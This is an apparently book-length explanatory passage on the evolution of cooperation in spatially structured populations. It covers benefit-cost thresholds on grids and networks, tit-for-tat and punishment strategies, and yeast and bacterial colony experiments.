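The rule comes from comparing a cooperator and a defector that both border the cell of a player that has just died. The dead player's strategy affected both scores equally, so only their k − 1 other neighbours matter. Let q_C be the chance that one of the cooperator's other neighbours cooperates, and q_D the same chance for the defector. The cooperator collects b(k − 1)q_C and pays ck, while the defector collects b(k − 1)q_D and pays nothing. The cooperator's advantage is

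b(k − 1)(q_C − q_D) − ck.

Drift determines the difference between q_C and q_D. When a cooperator's offspring fills a defector's cell, the new cooperator has one cooperating neighbour, its parent, and each of its other k − 1 neighbours cooperates with probability q_D. The grid therefore gains 1 + (k − 1)q_D pairs of cooperators on average. When a defector's offspring fills a cooperator's cell, the grid loses (k − 1)q_C pairs on average. Under drift the two events are equally common. The number of pairs settles much faster than the overall share of cooperators, and once it has settled, gains equal losses, so (k − 1)(q_C − q_D) = 1.

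A cooperator therefore has, on average, one more cooperating neighbour than its rival. That neighbour gives it a benefit b, and cooperating with all k neighbours costs ck, so its advantage is b − ck. With k = 4, b = 5 and c = 1, the advantage is 5 − 4 = 1.

Ohtsuki and colleagues derived the rule with pair approximation and checked it with a million simulation runs per setting, on networks of 100 and 500 players with w = 0.01. The rule fitted rings, grids and random networks well, although the simulated threshold was somewhat above k, especially when k was 10. They also found that the threshold is k + 2 when the player who is revising competes with its neighbours for its own cell, because a defector at a border usually scores well and so tends to keep its place.

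Ohtsuki and colleagues compare their rule with an earlier model by Minus van Baalen and David Rand, in which some cells are empty. In that model, a few cooperators can start to increase if b/c is above k²/(k − 1), which is 5.33 for k = 4. The thresholds differ because van Baalen and Rand's condition concerns only the early growth of rare cooperators, while the takeover probability also depends on everything that happens afterwards.

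### Small grids and starting arrangements

The rule b/c > k assumes a population much larger than the number of neighbours. For N players with k neighbours each, the exact threshold under weak selection is

(b/c)* = (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

With N = 100 and k = 4, the threshold is 98/23, or about 4.26. With k = 10 it is 12.25, which explains much of the gap in the simulations. The threshold becomes infinite when N = 2k. In smaller populations, a cooperator's rivals get so much of the benefit that no value of b is high enough.

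This formula applies to a single cooperator, and also to any number of cooperators placed at random. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs*, worked out the threshold for every possible arrangement. Let y be the share of cooperators and A = N·y(1 − y). Let m be the chance that a random player cooperates and a random neighbour of that player defects. For each cell, multiply the share of its neighbours that cooperate by the share that defect, and let g be the average of these products. Then

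(b/c)* = k(A − m)/(A − km − kg).

For a three-by-three block on a 10 × 10 four-neighbour grid with joined edges, A is 8.19, m is 0.03 and g is 0.04, so the threshold is 4.13. The table compares other arrangements on the same grid. The last column gives the takeover probability for b = 5, c = 1 and w = 0.001.

| Cooperators at the start | Threshold for b/c | Takeover under pure drift | Takeover with selection |
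|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.26 | 1% | 1.03% |
| Nine, in a block | 4.13 | 9% | 9.35% |
| Nine, in a single row | 4.20 | 9% | 9.31% |
| Nine, scattered, no defector touching two | 4.29 | 9% | 9.27% |
| Fifty, in a straight stripe five rows wide | 4.07 | 50% | 51.1% |

The block still does best and the scattered cooperators worst, but the difference is far smaller than under copy-the-best. Chen and colleagues proved that the thresholds for all arrangements converge to k as the population grows.

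In very small populations, the arrangement can decide whether selection favours cooperators at all. On one network of nine players with four neighbours each, selection favours a single cooperator only if b/c is above 28, but for one arrangement of several cooperators no ratio is high enough. On another small network, no ratio is high enough for a single cooperator, but the threshold for a certain group is 42. Placing a second cooperator next to the first always lowers the threshold if N is above 2k, whereas placing it at least three steps away raises it. On a network of 12 players with three neighbours each, the threshold is 5 for one cooperator and 6 for three that are all at least three steps apart.

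### Rivals that stand next to each other

Under birth-death updating, selection never favours cooperators. A cooperator and a defector now compete directly across their border, each trying to place its offspring in the other's cell. The cooperator again has one more cooperating neighbour among its k − 1 other neighbours, which is worth b. But the defector also gains b from having the cooperator itself as a neighbour. The two benefits cancel, leaving the cooperator with the cost, ck. Chen and colleagues proved that this holds for every arrangement on networks where all players have the same number of neighbours.

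The same calculation applies when a player compares its score with that of one random neighbour, as under the Fermi rule. The two players are again next to each other, so with weak selection the comparison always favours the defector.

*Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations* (Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues, 2013) responds to this sensitivity to the order of birth and death. Real populations follow neither order strictly, so the paper proposes a rule that mixes the two. If a share p of the replacements follow death-birth updating and the rest follow birth-death, comparing the rivals' scores gives the cooperator an average advantage of p(b − ck) − (1 − p)ck, or pb − ck. In a large population, b/c must therefore exceed k/p, and only pure birth-death updating (p = 0) rules cooperators out completely. With half of each, cooperators on the four-neighbour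 grid need b/c above 8.

Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, compared four orders of events on networks where every player has the same total weight of links. Two of these orders never favoured cooperators, and under those two the condition depended only on N, not on the layout of the network.

### The equation behind the grid

Pair approximation ignores loops, so the derivation above is not a proof for a grid. Cox, Durrett and Perkins (2011), in *Voter Model Perturbations and Reaction Diffusion Equations*, gave a proof for infinite grids of three or more dimensions. They studied processes, including games with small w, in which each cell follows the voter model with a small extra term in its rate of change.

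Their theorem looks at the grid from far away and over a long time. If w = ε², the distance between cells shrinks to ε and time runs 1/ε² times as fast. On this scale, cells copy each other very quickly while selection acts at an ordinary pace. Around any point, the cells are therefore always close to the lasting mixture that the voter model would produce for the local share of cooperators, u. Selection changes u at the average rate that it would have in that mixture. As ε goes to zero, u follows a reaction-diffusion equation,

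∂u/∂t = D∇²u + f(u),

where f(u) is this average rate. The theorem needs at least three dimensions because the voter model has no lasting mixture on an endless line or square grid.

Under death-birth updating on the cubic grid, with payoffs averaged over the six neighbours, the equation for the game with a benefit and a cost is

∂u/∂t = (1/6)∇²u + h(b/6 − c)·u(1 − u),

where h, about 0.66, is the chance that the random walks of two neighbouring cells never meet. The sign of the last term is the sign of b/c − 6, so the rule b/c > k holds exactly for small w.

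If b/c is above 6, f(u) is positive for every u between 0 and 1, so cooperators need no critical patch, unlike in the stag hunt. In the equation, starting from any patch, the share of cooperators approaches 1 in a region whose edge advances at a constant speed. On the grid, a few cooperators can still die out by chance, so the theorem guarantees a takeover only when infinitely many are present at the start.

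Other games give f(u) a different shape. In the stag hunt, f(u) has an unstable zero between 0 and 1. In the snowdrift game, it can have a stable zero there, and both strategies then persist near that share.

Durrett showed that f is the replicator equation for a game with changed payoffs. The grid leaves R and P alone, raises S by some amount θ and lowers T by the same amount. Ohtsuki and Nowak had found this form earlier with pair approximation, which for death-birth updating gives

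θ = [(R + S − T − P) − k(S − T)/(k + 1)]/(k − 2).

With b = 9, c = 1 and k = 6, θ is about 1.64. This changes S from −1 to 0.64 and T from 9 to 7.36, while R stays at 8 and P at 0. Cooperating is now the better reply to both strategies, so the grid has removed the prisoner's dilemma. Under birth-death updating, θ is −0.5, which makes the dilemma worse by lowering S to −1.5 and raising T to 9.5.

On the actual cubic grid, θ depends on the probabilities that several random walks meet, so its value differs a little from the approximation. But the threshold for the game with a benefit and a cost is the same.

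### From one game to all games

In the stag hunt, the condition for cooperators had the form σR + S > T + σP. Corina Tarnita and colleagues argued that under weak selection every two-strategy game has a condition of this form, and that σ does not depend on the payoffs, as long as the copying rule treats the two strategies alike and responds smoothly to small payoffs.

Putting R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0 into the condition gives σ(b − c) − c > b, which rearranges, for σ above 1, to

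b/c > (σ + 1)/(σ − 1).

For death-birth updating in a large population, σ is (k + 1)/(k − 1) and the right-hand side is k. For birth-death updating, σ is 1 and the condition becomes −2c > 0, which is never true. Nowak and colleagues point out that σ can also be calculated from a single threshold for b/c. For 100 players with four neighbours, the threshold of 4.26 gives σ = 1.61, slightly less than the 5/3 of a large population.

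The formula also converts the results for copy-the-best at a straight border, which makes it easy to compare the rules.

| Rule | σ, four neighbours | b/c must exceed | σ, eight neighbours | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth-death, weak selection | 1 | no value is enough | 1 | no value is enough |
| Player competes for its own cell, weak selection | 7/5 | 6 | 11/9 | 10 |
| Death-birth, weak selection | 5/3 | 4 | 9/7 | 8 |
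| Copy-the-best, straight border | 3 | 2 | 5/3 | 4 |

In the game with a benefit and a cost, selection that favours a lone cooperator always disfavours a lone defector. This is not true of every game. In a large well-mixed population, selection favours a lone newcomer in a stag hunt only if the share it needs is below 1/3. In Durrett's original stag hunt, each strategy needs a half, so selection opposes a lone stag hunter among hare hunters and also a lone hare hunter among stag hunters. On a large four-neighbour grid with death-birth updating, the condition for a lone stag hunter given by Ohtsuki and colleagues is

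25R + 23S > 13T + 35P.

With R = 3, S = 0, T = 2 and P = 1, the condition becomes 75 > 61, so selection now favours the lone stag hunter. It still opposes the lone hare hunter, because the corresponding condition would require 71 > 105.

### Any network

Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, found the exact threshold under death-birth updating for any network, including networks whose links differ in strength. They traced ancestors backwards with the merging random walks of the voter model. Let t_n be the average time until two walks meet if they start at the two ends of a random walk of n steps. It also equals the time that the players at those two ends spend with different strategies before one strategy takes over. The threshold is

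(b/c)* = t₂/(t₃ − t₁).

The subscript in each t is a number of steps from a cooperator. The cooperator's rivals for an empty cell are two steps away, so t₂ measures how long the cooperator bears a cost that a rival does not. Its own neighbours are one step away and its rivals' neighbours are three steps away, so t₃ − t₁ measures how much more often the cooperator receives a benefit than a rival does.

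On a network of 100 players with four neighbours each, t₁ is 99, t₂ is 98 and t₃ is 122, whatever the layout. The threshold is 98/23, or about 4.26, as before. A square grid, a kagome grid and a random network with the same N and k therefore all have the same threshold, and the triangles that help cooperators under strong selection make no difference here.

In large networks where no player is too dominant, the threshold is roughly one divided by the average chance that a player's randomly chosen neighbour would choose that player in return. This chance is 1/k with k equal links, but unequal links can raise it. Suppose each player on a large four-neighbour grid has one link ten times as strong as its other three, so that the cells form pairs. Most interaction and copying then happen within pairs, and the threshold falls from 4 to (10 + 3)²/(10² + 3), or about 1.64. Allen and colleagues conclude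 that strong pairwise ties help cooperation most.

On a star, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. Every walk with an odd number of steps leads from the hub to an outer player or the reverse, so t₁ equals t₃. A star does, however, help newcomers with a fixed advantage under birth-death updating. Joining the hubs of two large stars with a single link lowers the benefit-over-cost threshold to 5/2.

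These cases show that the average number of neighbours is only a rough guide to the threshold when players have different numbers of neighbours. Allen and colleagues calculated thresholds for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players. In 71% of them, a high enough ratio favoured cooperators, and in those networks the threshold was always above the average number of neighbours. Most of the others had a negative threshold, which means that selection can favour players who harm their neighbours at a cost to themselves. But in a large cluster of stars with linked hubs, the threshold is 3/2, which is below the average of 2 neighbours.

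Researchers have since extended this method:

- The calculation requires an equation for every pair of players, which is almost half a million equations for 1,000 players. *Meeting times on graphs in near-cubic time* (2026) presents a faster method and applies it to eight Facebook networks.
- *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (2026) gives the takeover probability from any starting arrangement on a network where players may have different numbers of neighbours. Each cooperator counts in proportion to its chance of being the common ancestor under pure drift.
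- In *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*, some players revise their strategies more often than others. If players with many neighbours revise less often than players with few, the threshold falls below the average number of neighbours. If they revise more often, it rises above it.
- *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) lets the game itself change with the players' actions, and finds that this can lower the threshold under death-birth updating.

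### Limits of the rule

The rule averages over all the configurations that drift produces, so it can be wrong for the one on the grid at a given moment. When cooperators and defectors meet at a straight border on the four-neighbour grid under death-birth updating with small w, a border defector is more likely to be replaced by a cooperator than the reverse whenever b/c is above 12/7 (about 1.7). With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators therefore advance at first. But drift soon makes the border ragged, and defectors then gain from the cooperators that stick out. Over the whole run, cooperators do worse than under pure drift, because b/c is 3 and each cell has 4 neighbours. The stripe of fifty cooperators in the table also starts with straight borders, yet its threshold is 4.07.

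A favoured strategy can also be very unlikely to succeed. The lone cooperator in the table has a 1.03% chance of taking over. The threshold shows where selection starts to raise this chance, but not by how much. For this reason, *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) argues that the threshold is not enough on its own to compare how well two networks support cooperation.

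"Weak" has two meanings in these results, as Durrett notes. In a finite population, it usually means that w is at most of the order of 1/N, so selection must become weaker as the grid grows. In the theorem of Cox and colleagues, the grid is infinite and w is small but fixed. The finite-size formula covers square grids, and the theorem covers grids of three or more dimensions. Neither covers a very large square grid with a small fixed w, the case closest to most simulations of patches.

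Allen and colleagues used several networks of 100 players to test how far their formula holds beyond weak selection. It remained accurate when cooperating reduced fitness by 2.5%, about the reduction other researchers had measured for a cooperative behaviour in yeast.

Stronger selection can reverse this result. On the four-neighbour grid with c = 1, a lone cooperator has a payoff of −4. If w = 1/4, its fitness is 1 − 4/4 = 0, so it can never fill an empty cell and is certain to die out, even if b is 100. Weak selection would favour it for any b above about 4. Stronger selection can also help cooperators. When players copy one random neighbour, weak selection always works against cooperation, but Hauert and Szabó found that cooperators survived under the Fermi rule with little noise when the benefit was large enough.

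## Tit-for-tat and punishers: when two cooperative strategies are equal and a third is not

In the games so far, players treat all their neighbours alike and play each of them once before anyone copies. If the same neighbours play each other repeatedly, a player can respond to the other's earlier moves. The best-known such strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's previous move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980.

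A tit-for-tat player cooperates in every round with another tit-for-tat player or with a plain cooperator, who always cooperates. The two strategies therefore earn the same until a defector appears. Cooperators who punish defectors also earn the same as plain cooperators until then, because punishing lowers their payoff only when someone defects.

### Why one tit-for-tat player fails and two can succeed

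Suppose that after each round the same two players meet again with probability w, so a game lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. A defector exploits a tit-for-tat player in the first round, and both defect from then on. The table gives the total payoffs, and the averages per round for T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

| Player | Opponent | Total payoff | Average per round | At w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
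| Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat | R/(1 − w) | 3 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | Defector | S + wP/(1 − w) | w | 0.9 |
| Defector | Tit-for-tat | T + wP/(1 − w) | 5 − 4w | 1.4 |
| Defector | Defector | P/(1 − w) | 1 | 1 |

When w is above 1/2, this is a stag hunt. In a well-mixed population, tit-for-tat then spreads only if its share is above (1 − w)/(3w − 1), which is about 6% at w = 0.9.

A lone tit-for-tat player always scores less than the defectors around it. On a line with w = 0.9, it scores 1.8, while each neighbouring defector scores 2.4, made up of 1.4 against the tit-for-tat player and 1 against another defector. Longer games narrow this gap but don't close it, because the lone player always loses the first round. Two adjacent tit-for-tat players score 3.9 each, while the defectors next to them still score 2.4. On the four-neighbour grid under copy-the-best, a lone tit-for-tat player scores 3.6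 and its neighbours score 4.4, so it disappears. Each player in a pair scores 5.7 while the neighbouring defectors still score 4.4, so the pair converts all six of them. A pair of plain cooperators on the same grid would score 3 each, and the defectors next to them would score 8.

Nakamaru, Matsuda and Iwasa (1997), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in a Lattice-Structured Population*, simulated tit-for-tat against defectors on a ring of 500 players. In their model, a player's death rate falls exponentially with its score, and a copy of a random neighbour fills the empty cell. Defectors took over the whole ring when w was below 0.6, and tit-for-tat did when w was above 0.6, whether tit-for-tat started at 10% or 90% of the players.

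This value comes from the scores at a border. Each border player has one neighbour of each kind, so the tit-for-tat player scores 3 + w and the defector scores (5 − 4w) + 1. These scores are equal at w = 0.6, and tit-for-tat is risk-dominant above that value.

On the ring, even a lone tit-for-tat player can succeed by luck. At w = 0.9, it has a 53% chance of disappearing before it gains a second cell. Once tit-for-tat holds two or more cells, the next change is a gain 57% of the time. These odds give a lone player about a 19% chance of starting a takeover on a long line, compared with close to zero in a large well-mixed population.

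On the ring, living among similar neighbours helps tit-for-tat when it is rare, but defectors can invade it more easily when it is common. In a well-mixed population, tit-for-tat resists a few defectors whenever w is above 0.5, but on the ring w must be above 0.6. Nakamaru and colleagues attribute the difference to spite. A player that lowers a neighbour's score hastens that neighbour's death and may then fill the empty cell, which favours defectors.

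On the eight-neighbour grid, the outcome depended on the starting share of tit-for-tat. At w = 0.6 on a 100 × 100 grid, tit-for-tat won all 50 runs that started with 70% or 90% tit-for-tat, and defectors won every run that started with 50% tit-for-tat or less. When w was above about 0.7, tit-for-tat could invade even when rare. According to the paper, this dependence on the start should disappear on an infinite grid, as in other stag hunts.

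### An advancing wave of players who move

Players in these simulations never leave their cells. Ferrière and Michod (1995), in *Invading wave of cooperation in a spatial iterated prisoner's dilemma*, found that tit-for-tat can spread among mobile players as a travelling wave, even from extreme rarity, but only if mobility is substantial. Many researchers had expected movement to hurt tit-for-tat, since a mobile defector can exploit one player and move on before that player retaliates.

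Their fuller account, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Spatially Heterogeneous Populations* (Ferrière and Michod, 1996), places players on a line along which they move at random. The probability w of meeting the same partner again follows from how far the players move, how long they live and how often they play. For a game with a benefit b and a cost c, their condition for tit-for-tat to advance works out as

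(wb − c)/((1 − w)c) > (μ₁/μ₂)^0.61,

where μ₁ is the mobility of tit-for-tat players and μ₂ that of defectors. If both are equally mobile, this is risk dominance again, and tit-for-tat advances when the cost ratio r is below w/(2 − w). If tit-for-tat players are twice as mobile, the right-hand side rises to about 1.5, which makes an advance harder for a given w.

But mobility also changes w. Taking both effects into account, Ferrière and Michod found that tit-for-tat can invade only if the defectors' mobility exceeds a minimum. The tit-for-tat players must also be about as mobile as the defectors or somewhat more so, though they can be much more mobile if the cost ratio is low.

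They give two reasons why movement helps. Tit-for-tat players who leave their cluster are more likely to meet each other at the front if they move a lot, and a mobile player is more likely to stay with a moving defector long enough to retaliate. In a simplified model with a cluster 20 cells wide, the chance that a player leaves the cluster and is paired with another member outside it peaks at about 20%, at high mobility. The model has no payoffs, so it illustrates the explanation but doesn't test it.

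Tit-for-tat, once established, is most at risk from defectors that are either much more mobile than its own players or almost immobile.

### How drift lets defectors back in

After tit-for-tat has eliminated the defectors, a few plain cooperators may appear among the tit-for-tat players. If nobody makes mistakes, everyone earns 3 per round. If players sometimes copy neighbours with equal scores, the two strategies drift as in the voter model, so the plain cooperators' share can rise by chance.

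The proportion of tit-for-tat players to plain cooperators matters once defectors are present. Suppose w = 0.9 and a straight border on the eight-neighbour grid separates defectors from a mixture of these cooperative strategies. A defector on the border has five defectors and three players from the mixture as neighbours. It gets 1.4 from each tit-for-tat player and 5 from each plain cooperator. On the other side of the border, a tit-for-tat player scores 17.7 and a plain cooperator scores 15.

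| Plain cooperators among the three | Defector's score | Whom the defector outscores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 | nobody |
| 1 | 12.8 | nobody |
| 2 | 16.4 | plain cooperators only |
| 3 | 20.0 | everyone it touches |

If players copy only neighbours with higher scores, the defector cannot spread in the first two rows. It can spread in the last row, and none of the three opponents can replace it. The defector behaves the same way in every row and all three opponents start by cooperating, so the difference comes entirely from how the opponents respond to defection.

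If two of the eight neighbours of a lone defector in such a mixture are plain cooperators, the defector scores 18.4, which is less than any neighbour's score. With three, it scores 22 and its best neighbour scores 21.9, so it can spread. If plain cooperators are placed at random, about 4% of cells have at least three of them as neighbours when they make up 10% of the population, and about 20% of cells do when they make up 20%.

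Drift also gathers plain cooperators into patches. A defector in the middle of a patch scores 40, while each cooperator next to it scores 21, so defectors can enter long before plain cooperators are in the majority. They spread through the patch but stop where they meet tit-for-tat players, who outscore them and can take the cells back.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

The two cooperative strategies no longer score the same once players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns retaliating and average 2.5 per round until another mistake changes the pattern. Over a very long game, any error rate, however small, lowers their average to 2.25, which is what two players choosing at random would get. Two plain cooperators keep cooperating after a mistake.

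Champagne-Ruel and Charbonneau (2022), in *A Mutation Threshold for Cooperative Takeover*, ran all three strategies on a 128 × 128 eight-neighbour grid under copy-the-best, with games of 2,000 rounds. Without mistakes, defectors spread briefly, and then tit-for-tat took most of the grid. When the typical error rate was about one in a million, tit-for-tat still eliminated the defectors quickly, but plain cooperators came to dominate. The population does not drift in these runs, because ties keep borders still under copy-the-best. Mistakes push it steadily towards plain cooperators, who cannot resist defectors.

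At a typical error rate of about 3%, the grid settled into a static pattern in which patches of plain cooperators survived among defectors. If we ignore the mistakes, these patches last for the same reason as isolated three-by-three blocks in the T-only game. With these payoffs, the middle cooperator of a block scores 24 and a defector beside a straight side scores at most 20, so the block survives. A defector in a dent would score 28 and invade.

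In another run, error rates could pass from player to player and mutate, and the pattern kept moving. Plain cooperators advanced in travelling fronts, and defectors then spread through the areas the cooperators had filled. The paper compares this to a forest-fire model, in which trees grow until a spark burns them down. Gaps between the colonies of plain cooperators kept the defectors from reaching all of them at once.

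A strategy can also compromise by forgiving some defections. Nowak and Sigmund found in 1992 that in a well-mixed population with mistakes, tit-for-tat gives way to a strategy that forgives a third of defections. *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grim, 1996) put the same strategies on a 100 × 100 grid with the copy-the-best rule. When small clusters of new strategies kept arriving, the winner usually forgave 50% or 60% of defections. The strategy that forgives a third resisted any single newcomer but fell to a cluster of four that forgave half.

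The payoffs show why a cluster succeeds where a single player fails. Let ε be a very small chance of defecting by mistake after the other player has cooperated. Grim's payoff formula then gives these averages per round:

| Player forgives | Opponent forgives | Average per round | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 − 2ε | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 3 − 3ε | 0 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 3 − 1.75ε | 1.25 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 3 − 3ε | 0 |

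Subtracting 3 − 3ε and dividing by ε gives the last column, which is the T-only game with T = 1.25. The more forgiving players correspond to cooperators and the less forgiving ones to defectors. At this T, under copy-the-best, a lone cooperator disappears and a two-by-two block grows, as in Grim's runs. Newcomers who forgive everything would face T = 5/3, where the kaleidoscope range ends on the eight-neighbour grid. Grim's block of 16 such players grew into an intricate symmetrical figure but did not take over the grid.

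Grim concluded that the best strategy forgives about two thirds of defections. It has the highest score against itself among the strategies that no small cluster seemed able to replace completely. This comes from a computer search over a few cluster shapes, not a proof. When only a random half or quarter of the cells updated at a time, the symmetrical patterns disappeared, but generous strategies were still favoured.

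### Punishers and the cooperators who leave punishing to others

Punishment raises the same problem in a public goods game. In *Punish, but not too hard* (2010), Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues put players on a four-neighbour grid where each belongs to five overlapping groups of five, one centred on itself and one on each neighbour. Contributions and the factor m work as in the public goods game of Flores and colleagues. Punishers are cooperators who also pay to fine every defector in their groups. Plain cooperators are "second-order free riders" because they benefit from the fines without paying for them. In a well-mixed population, plain cooperators displace the punishers, and then defectors displace the plain cooperators.

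The outcome on the grid depends on where the defectors are. The table gives scores for m = 3.8, a fine of 0.3 and a cost of 0.2, the values in one of the paper's runs. A defector pays the full fine in a group where the other four members are all punishers, and a punisher pays the full cost in a group where the other four are all defectors.

| Position | Plain cooperator | Defector facing it | Punisher | Defector facing it |
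|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defectors nearby | 14.00 | – | 14.00 | – |
| Straight border | 8.68 | 5.32 | 8.33 | 4.80 |
| Next to a lone defector | 12.48 | 15.20 | 12.38 | 13.70 |

On a straight border, a punisher lowers its own score by 0.35 and that of the defector it faces by about 0.53. A lone defector among punishers loses 1.5, because it pays the full fine in all five groups, while twelve punishers share the cost of punishing it. It still outscores its neighbours, but by much less than a lone defector among plain cooperators does. Under the Fermi rule with K = 0.5, as in the paper, a lone defector that compares scores with a neighbour copies a plain cooperator with probability 0.4% and a punisher with probability 6.7%.

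Punishers benefit from this only if they are separate from plain cooperators, who would share the protection without losing payoff by punishing. Early in a run, defectors spread almost everywhere, leaving small islands of mixed cooperators and punishers. Inside an island the two strategies score the same, so their proportions drift randomly, and because the islands are small, most soon contain only one strategy. Patches of cooperators and patches of punishers then meet defectors separately.

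Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions*, followed the contest at m = 4.4, with a fine and a cost of 0.1 each. Defectors were the most common at first, but after 100 time steps plain cooperators were ahead. Later, defectors filled the space between patches of plain cooperators and patches of punishers. They took cells from the plain cooperators, and punishers quickly occupied those cells. In the end, plain cooperators were gone, and a few defectors survived among a large majority of punishers.

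In this run the fine equals the cost of punishing, so on a straight border a punisher loses as much as the defector it faces and gains no advantage. The punishers' advantage must therefore come from uneven borders, where several punishers can fine the same defector at once if it sticks out into their territory.

### When the defectors disappear too early

If the fine is high compared with the cost, defectors die out while some plain cooperators remain. Helbing and colleagues report that punishers eventually win here too, because they are in the majority by then. Under drift, though, punishers that held 90% of the cells would still lose one run in ten.

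The same group tested this stage in *Defector-accelerated cooperativeness and punishment in public goods games with mutations* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010). On a 1,600 × 1,600 grid with 60% punishers, 40% plain cooperators and no defectors, the shares hardly changed. When players also switched to a random strategy with a probability of one in a million, punishers took over quickly. That is only two or three random switches per time step on the whole grid, but at m = 3.5 a defector that appears among plain cooperators spreads, and punishers then take the defectors' cells. Mutation rates of about 1% or more broke up the patches, and defectors took over.

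Some defectors may punish other defectors. In *Punish, but not too hard*, these punishing defectors could not survive alone, but when punishing had a low cost they spread together with plain cooperators, exploiting them while keeping other defectors away. With m = 3.8 and a cost of 0.01, this mixture kept ordinary defectors out at fines up to about 2.2. Punishing defectors also fine each other, so higher fines made them rarer. At fines above about 3.9 they died out, and the population behaved as if there were no punishment.

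### Starting from straight stripes

Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025), in *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, started some runs from straight stripes of defectors, plain cooperators, ordinary punishers and a new kind of punisher to see how each strategy fares at a clean border. In one version, the new punishers doubled both the fine and the cost of punishing in groups where at least half the members contributed. In the other, they doubled both where fewer than half did.

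With m = 2.5, a fine of 0.5 and a cost of 0.4 per punished defector, the scores along a straight border are as follows.

| Stripe facing the defectors | Its border players | Border defectors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cooperators | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary punishers | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Punishers that double where most contribute | 0.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 |
| Punishers that double where few contribute | −0.4 | −1.5 | 1.1 |

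Doubling punishment in groups where most players contribute gives the largest margin because of how the groups overlap at the border. In a group centred on a border punisher, four punishers fine one defector, so doubling costs each punisher little and hurts the defector a lot. In a group centred on a border defector, one punisher pays to fine four defectors.

All the differences are positive, but random copying makes the border uneven, which helps defectors. In the run where punishers doubled where most contribute, they advanced into the defectors, who disappeared. The grid ended with 7.5% plain cooperators, 49.5% ordinary punishers and 43% punishers of the new kind. Lee and colleagues call this an equilibrium, but the three strategies earn the same without defectors, so drift and rare mutations would keep changing their shares. In the other version, defectors had taken over the whole grid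 before time step 3,000.

The straight borders also affected the fine needed to overcome defectors. From random starts, the threshold was about 0.46 for punishers that double where most contribute and about 0.54 for the other version, in which ordinary punishers took over. The threshold for that other version fell to about 0.51 when the grid started as uniform blocks of 20 × 20 cells. Lee and colleagues conclude that the gap between the two versions comes partly from borders becoming rough, not only from the payoffs.

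## Tests with yeast colonies and with people on grids

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the payoffs, the copying rule and the starting arrangement. In an experiment with living players, the researcher controls only some of these. A microbe inherits its strategy from its parent cell, so the copying rule is known, but the payoffs depend on the chemistry of growth. When people play for money, the experimenter sets the payoffs, but the players choose their own moves. Experiments with microbes can therefore test whether spatial structure helps a strategy that loses in a well-mixed population, and experiments with people can test whether players copy high scorers.

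### A prisoner's dilemma in yeast

Yeast can live on sucrose, but it first has to split this sugar into glucose and fructose. Cells release an enzyme, invertase, that splits the sucrose in their surroundings, where other cells can take up the glucose and fructose too. Cells that make invertase are the cooperators, and cells without the gene act as defectors because they don't spend resources making it.

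When sucrose is almost the only food, yeast plays a snowdrift game. The review *Bottom-Up Approaches to Synthetic Cooperation in Microbial Communities* explains that cooperators have preferential access to the sugar they release, so defectors cannot eliminate them. A yeast colony on such food would be a poor test of the prisoner's dilemma, because rare cooperators would increase their share of the population even in a shaken flask, and defectors could not settle new ground without them.

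Van Dyken, Müller and colleagues (2013), in *Spatial population expansion promotes the evolution of cooperation*, removed both advantages. They added richer food, on which defectors could grow alone, though more slowly than cooperators. They also made the defectors resistant to cycloheximide, a drug that slows growth. The drug slowed only the cooperators, so its concentration set the growth disadvantage of cooperating.

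In shaken liquid, cooperators declined from every starting share at all four drug concentrations between 50 and 150 nanomolar. If the two strains could coexist, cooperators made up less than 1% of the population. But a colony of only cooperators grew faster than a colony of only defectors, so the game was a prisoner's dilemma.

Van Dyken and colleagues also placed small drops of the mixture on agar and let colonies grow outwards for a week. The cooperators' share of the colony at first fell about as fast as in liquid, and then rose. After seven days, cooperators were rare near the centre and more common towards the edge. Their share increased from starting values of 10% and 1% over a range of drug concentrations. On glucose, which yeast can use without invertase, cooperators brought no benefit, and adding the drug made their share fall from its starting value of 90%. The gain on sucrose therefore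 depended on the shared sugar.

### How a growing edge separates the strains

Chance alone can separate two strains at the edge of a colony. Hallatschek, Hersen and colleagues (2008), in *Genetic drift at expanding frontiers promotes gene segregation*, mixed two strains of the bacterium *E. coli* that differed only in the colour of a fluorescent protein. Neither strain had a measurable advantage, but a drop of about a million cells grew into a colony with a speckled centre and single-coloured sectors around it.

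Drift can matter even among a million cells, because only those near the edge leave descendants in new territory. The edge advanced by 0.013 micrometres per second and cells divided every 90 minutes, which implies a growing layer about 70 micrometres thick. Each new ring of the colony comes from this layer, so a strain can disappear from a stretch of the edge by chance. Behind the edge, the pattern of strains hardly changes.

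The boundaries between sectors wander as the colony grows. When two of them meet, the sector between them is cut off from the edge and stops spreading. This resembles the voter model on a ring, because the edge is a line of cells even though the colony covers a surface. *Life at the front of an expanding population* (Hallatschek and Nelson, 2008) models the boundaries as random walkers that vanish in pairs when they meet. On a straight edge, the number of sectors then halves each time the distance the colony has grown quadruples, and one strain eventually occupies the whole edge.

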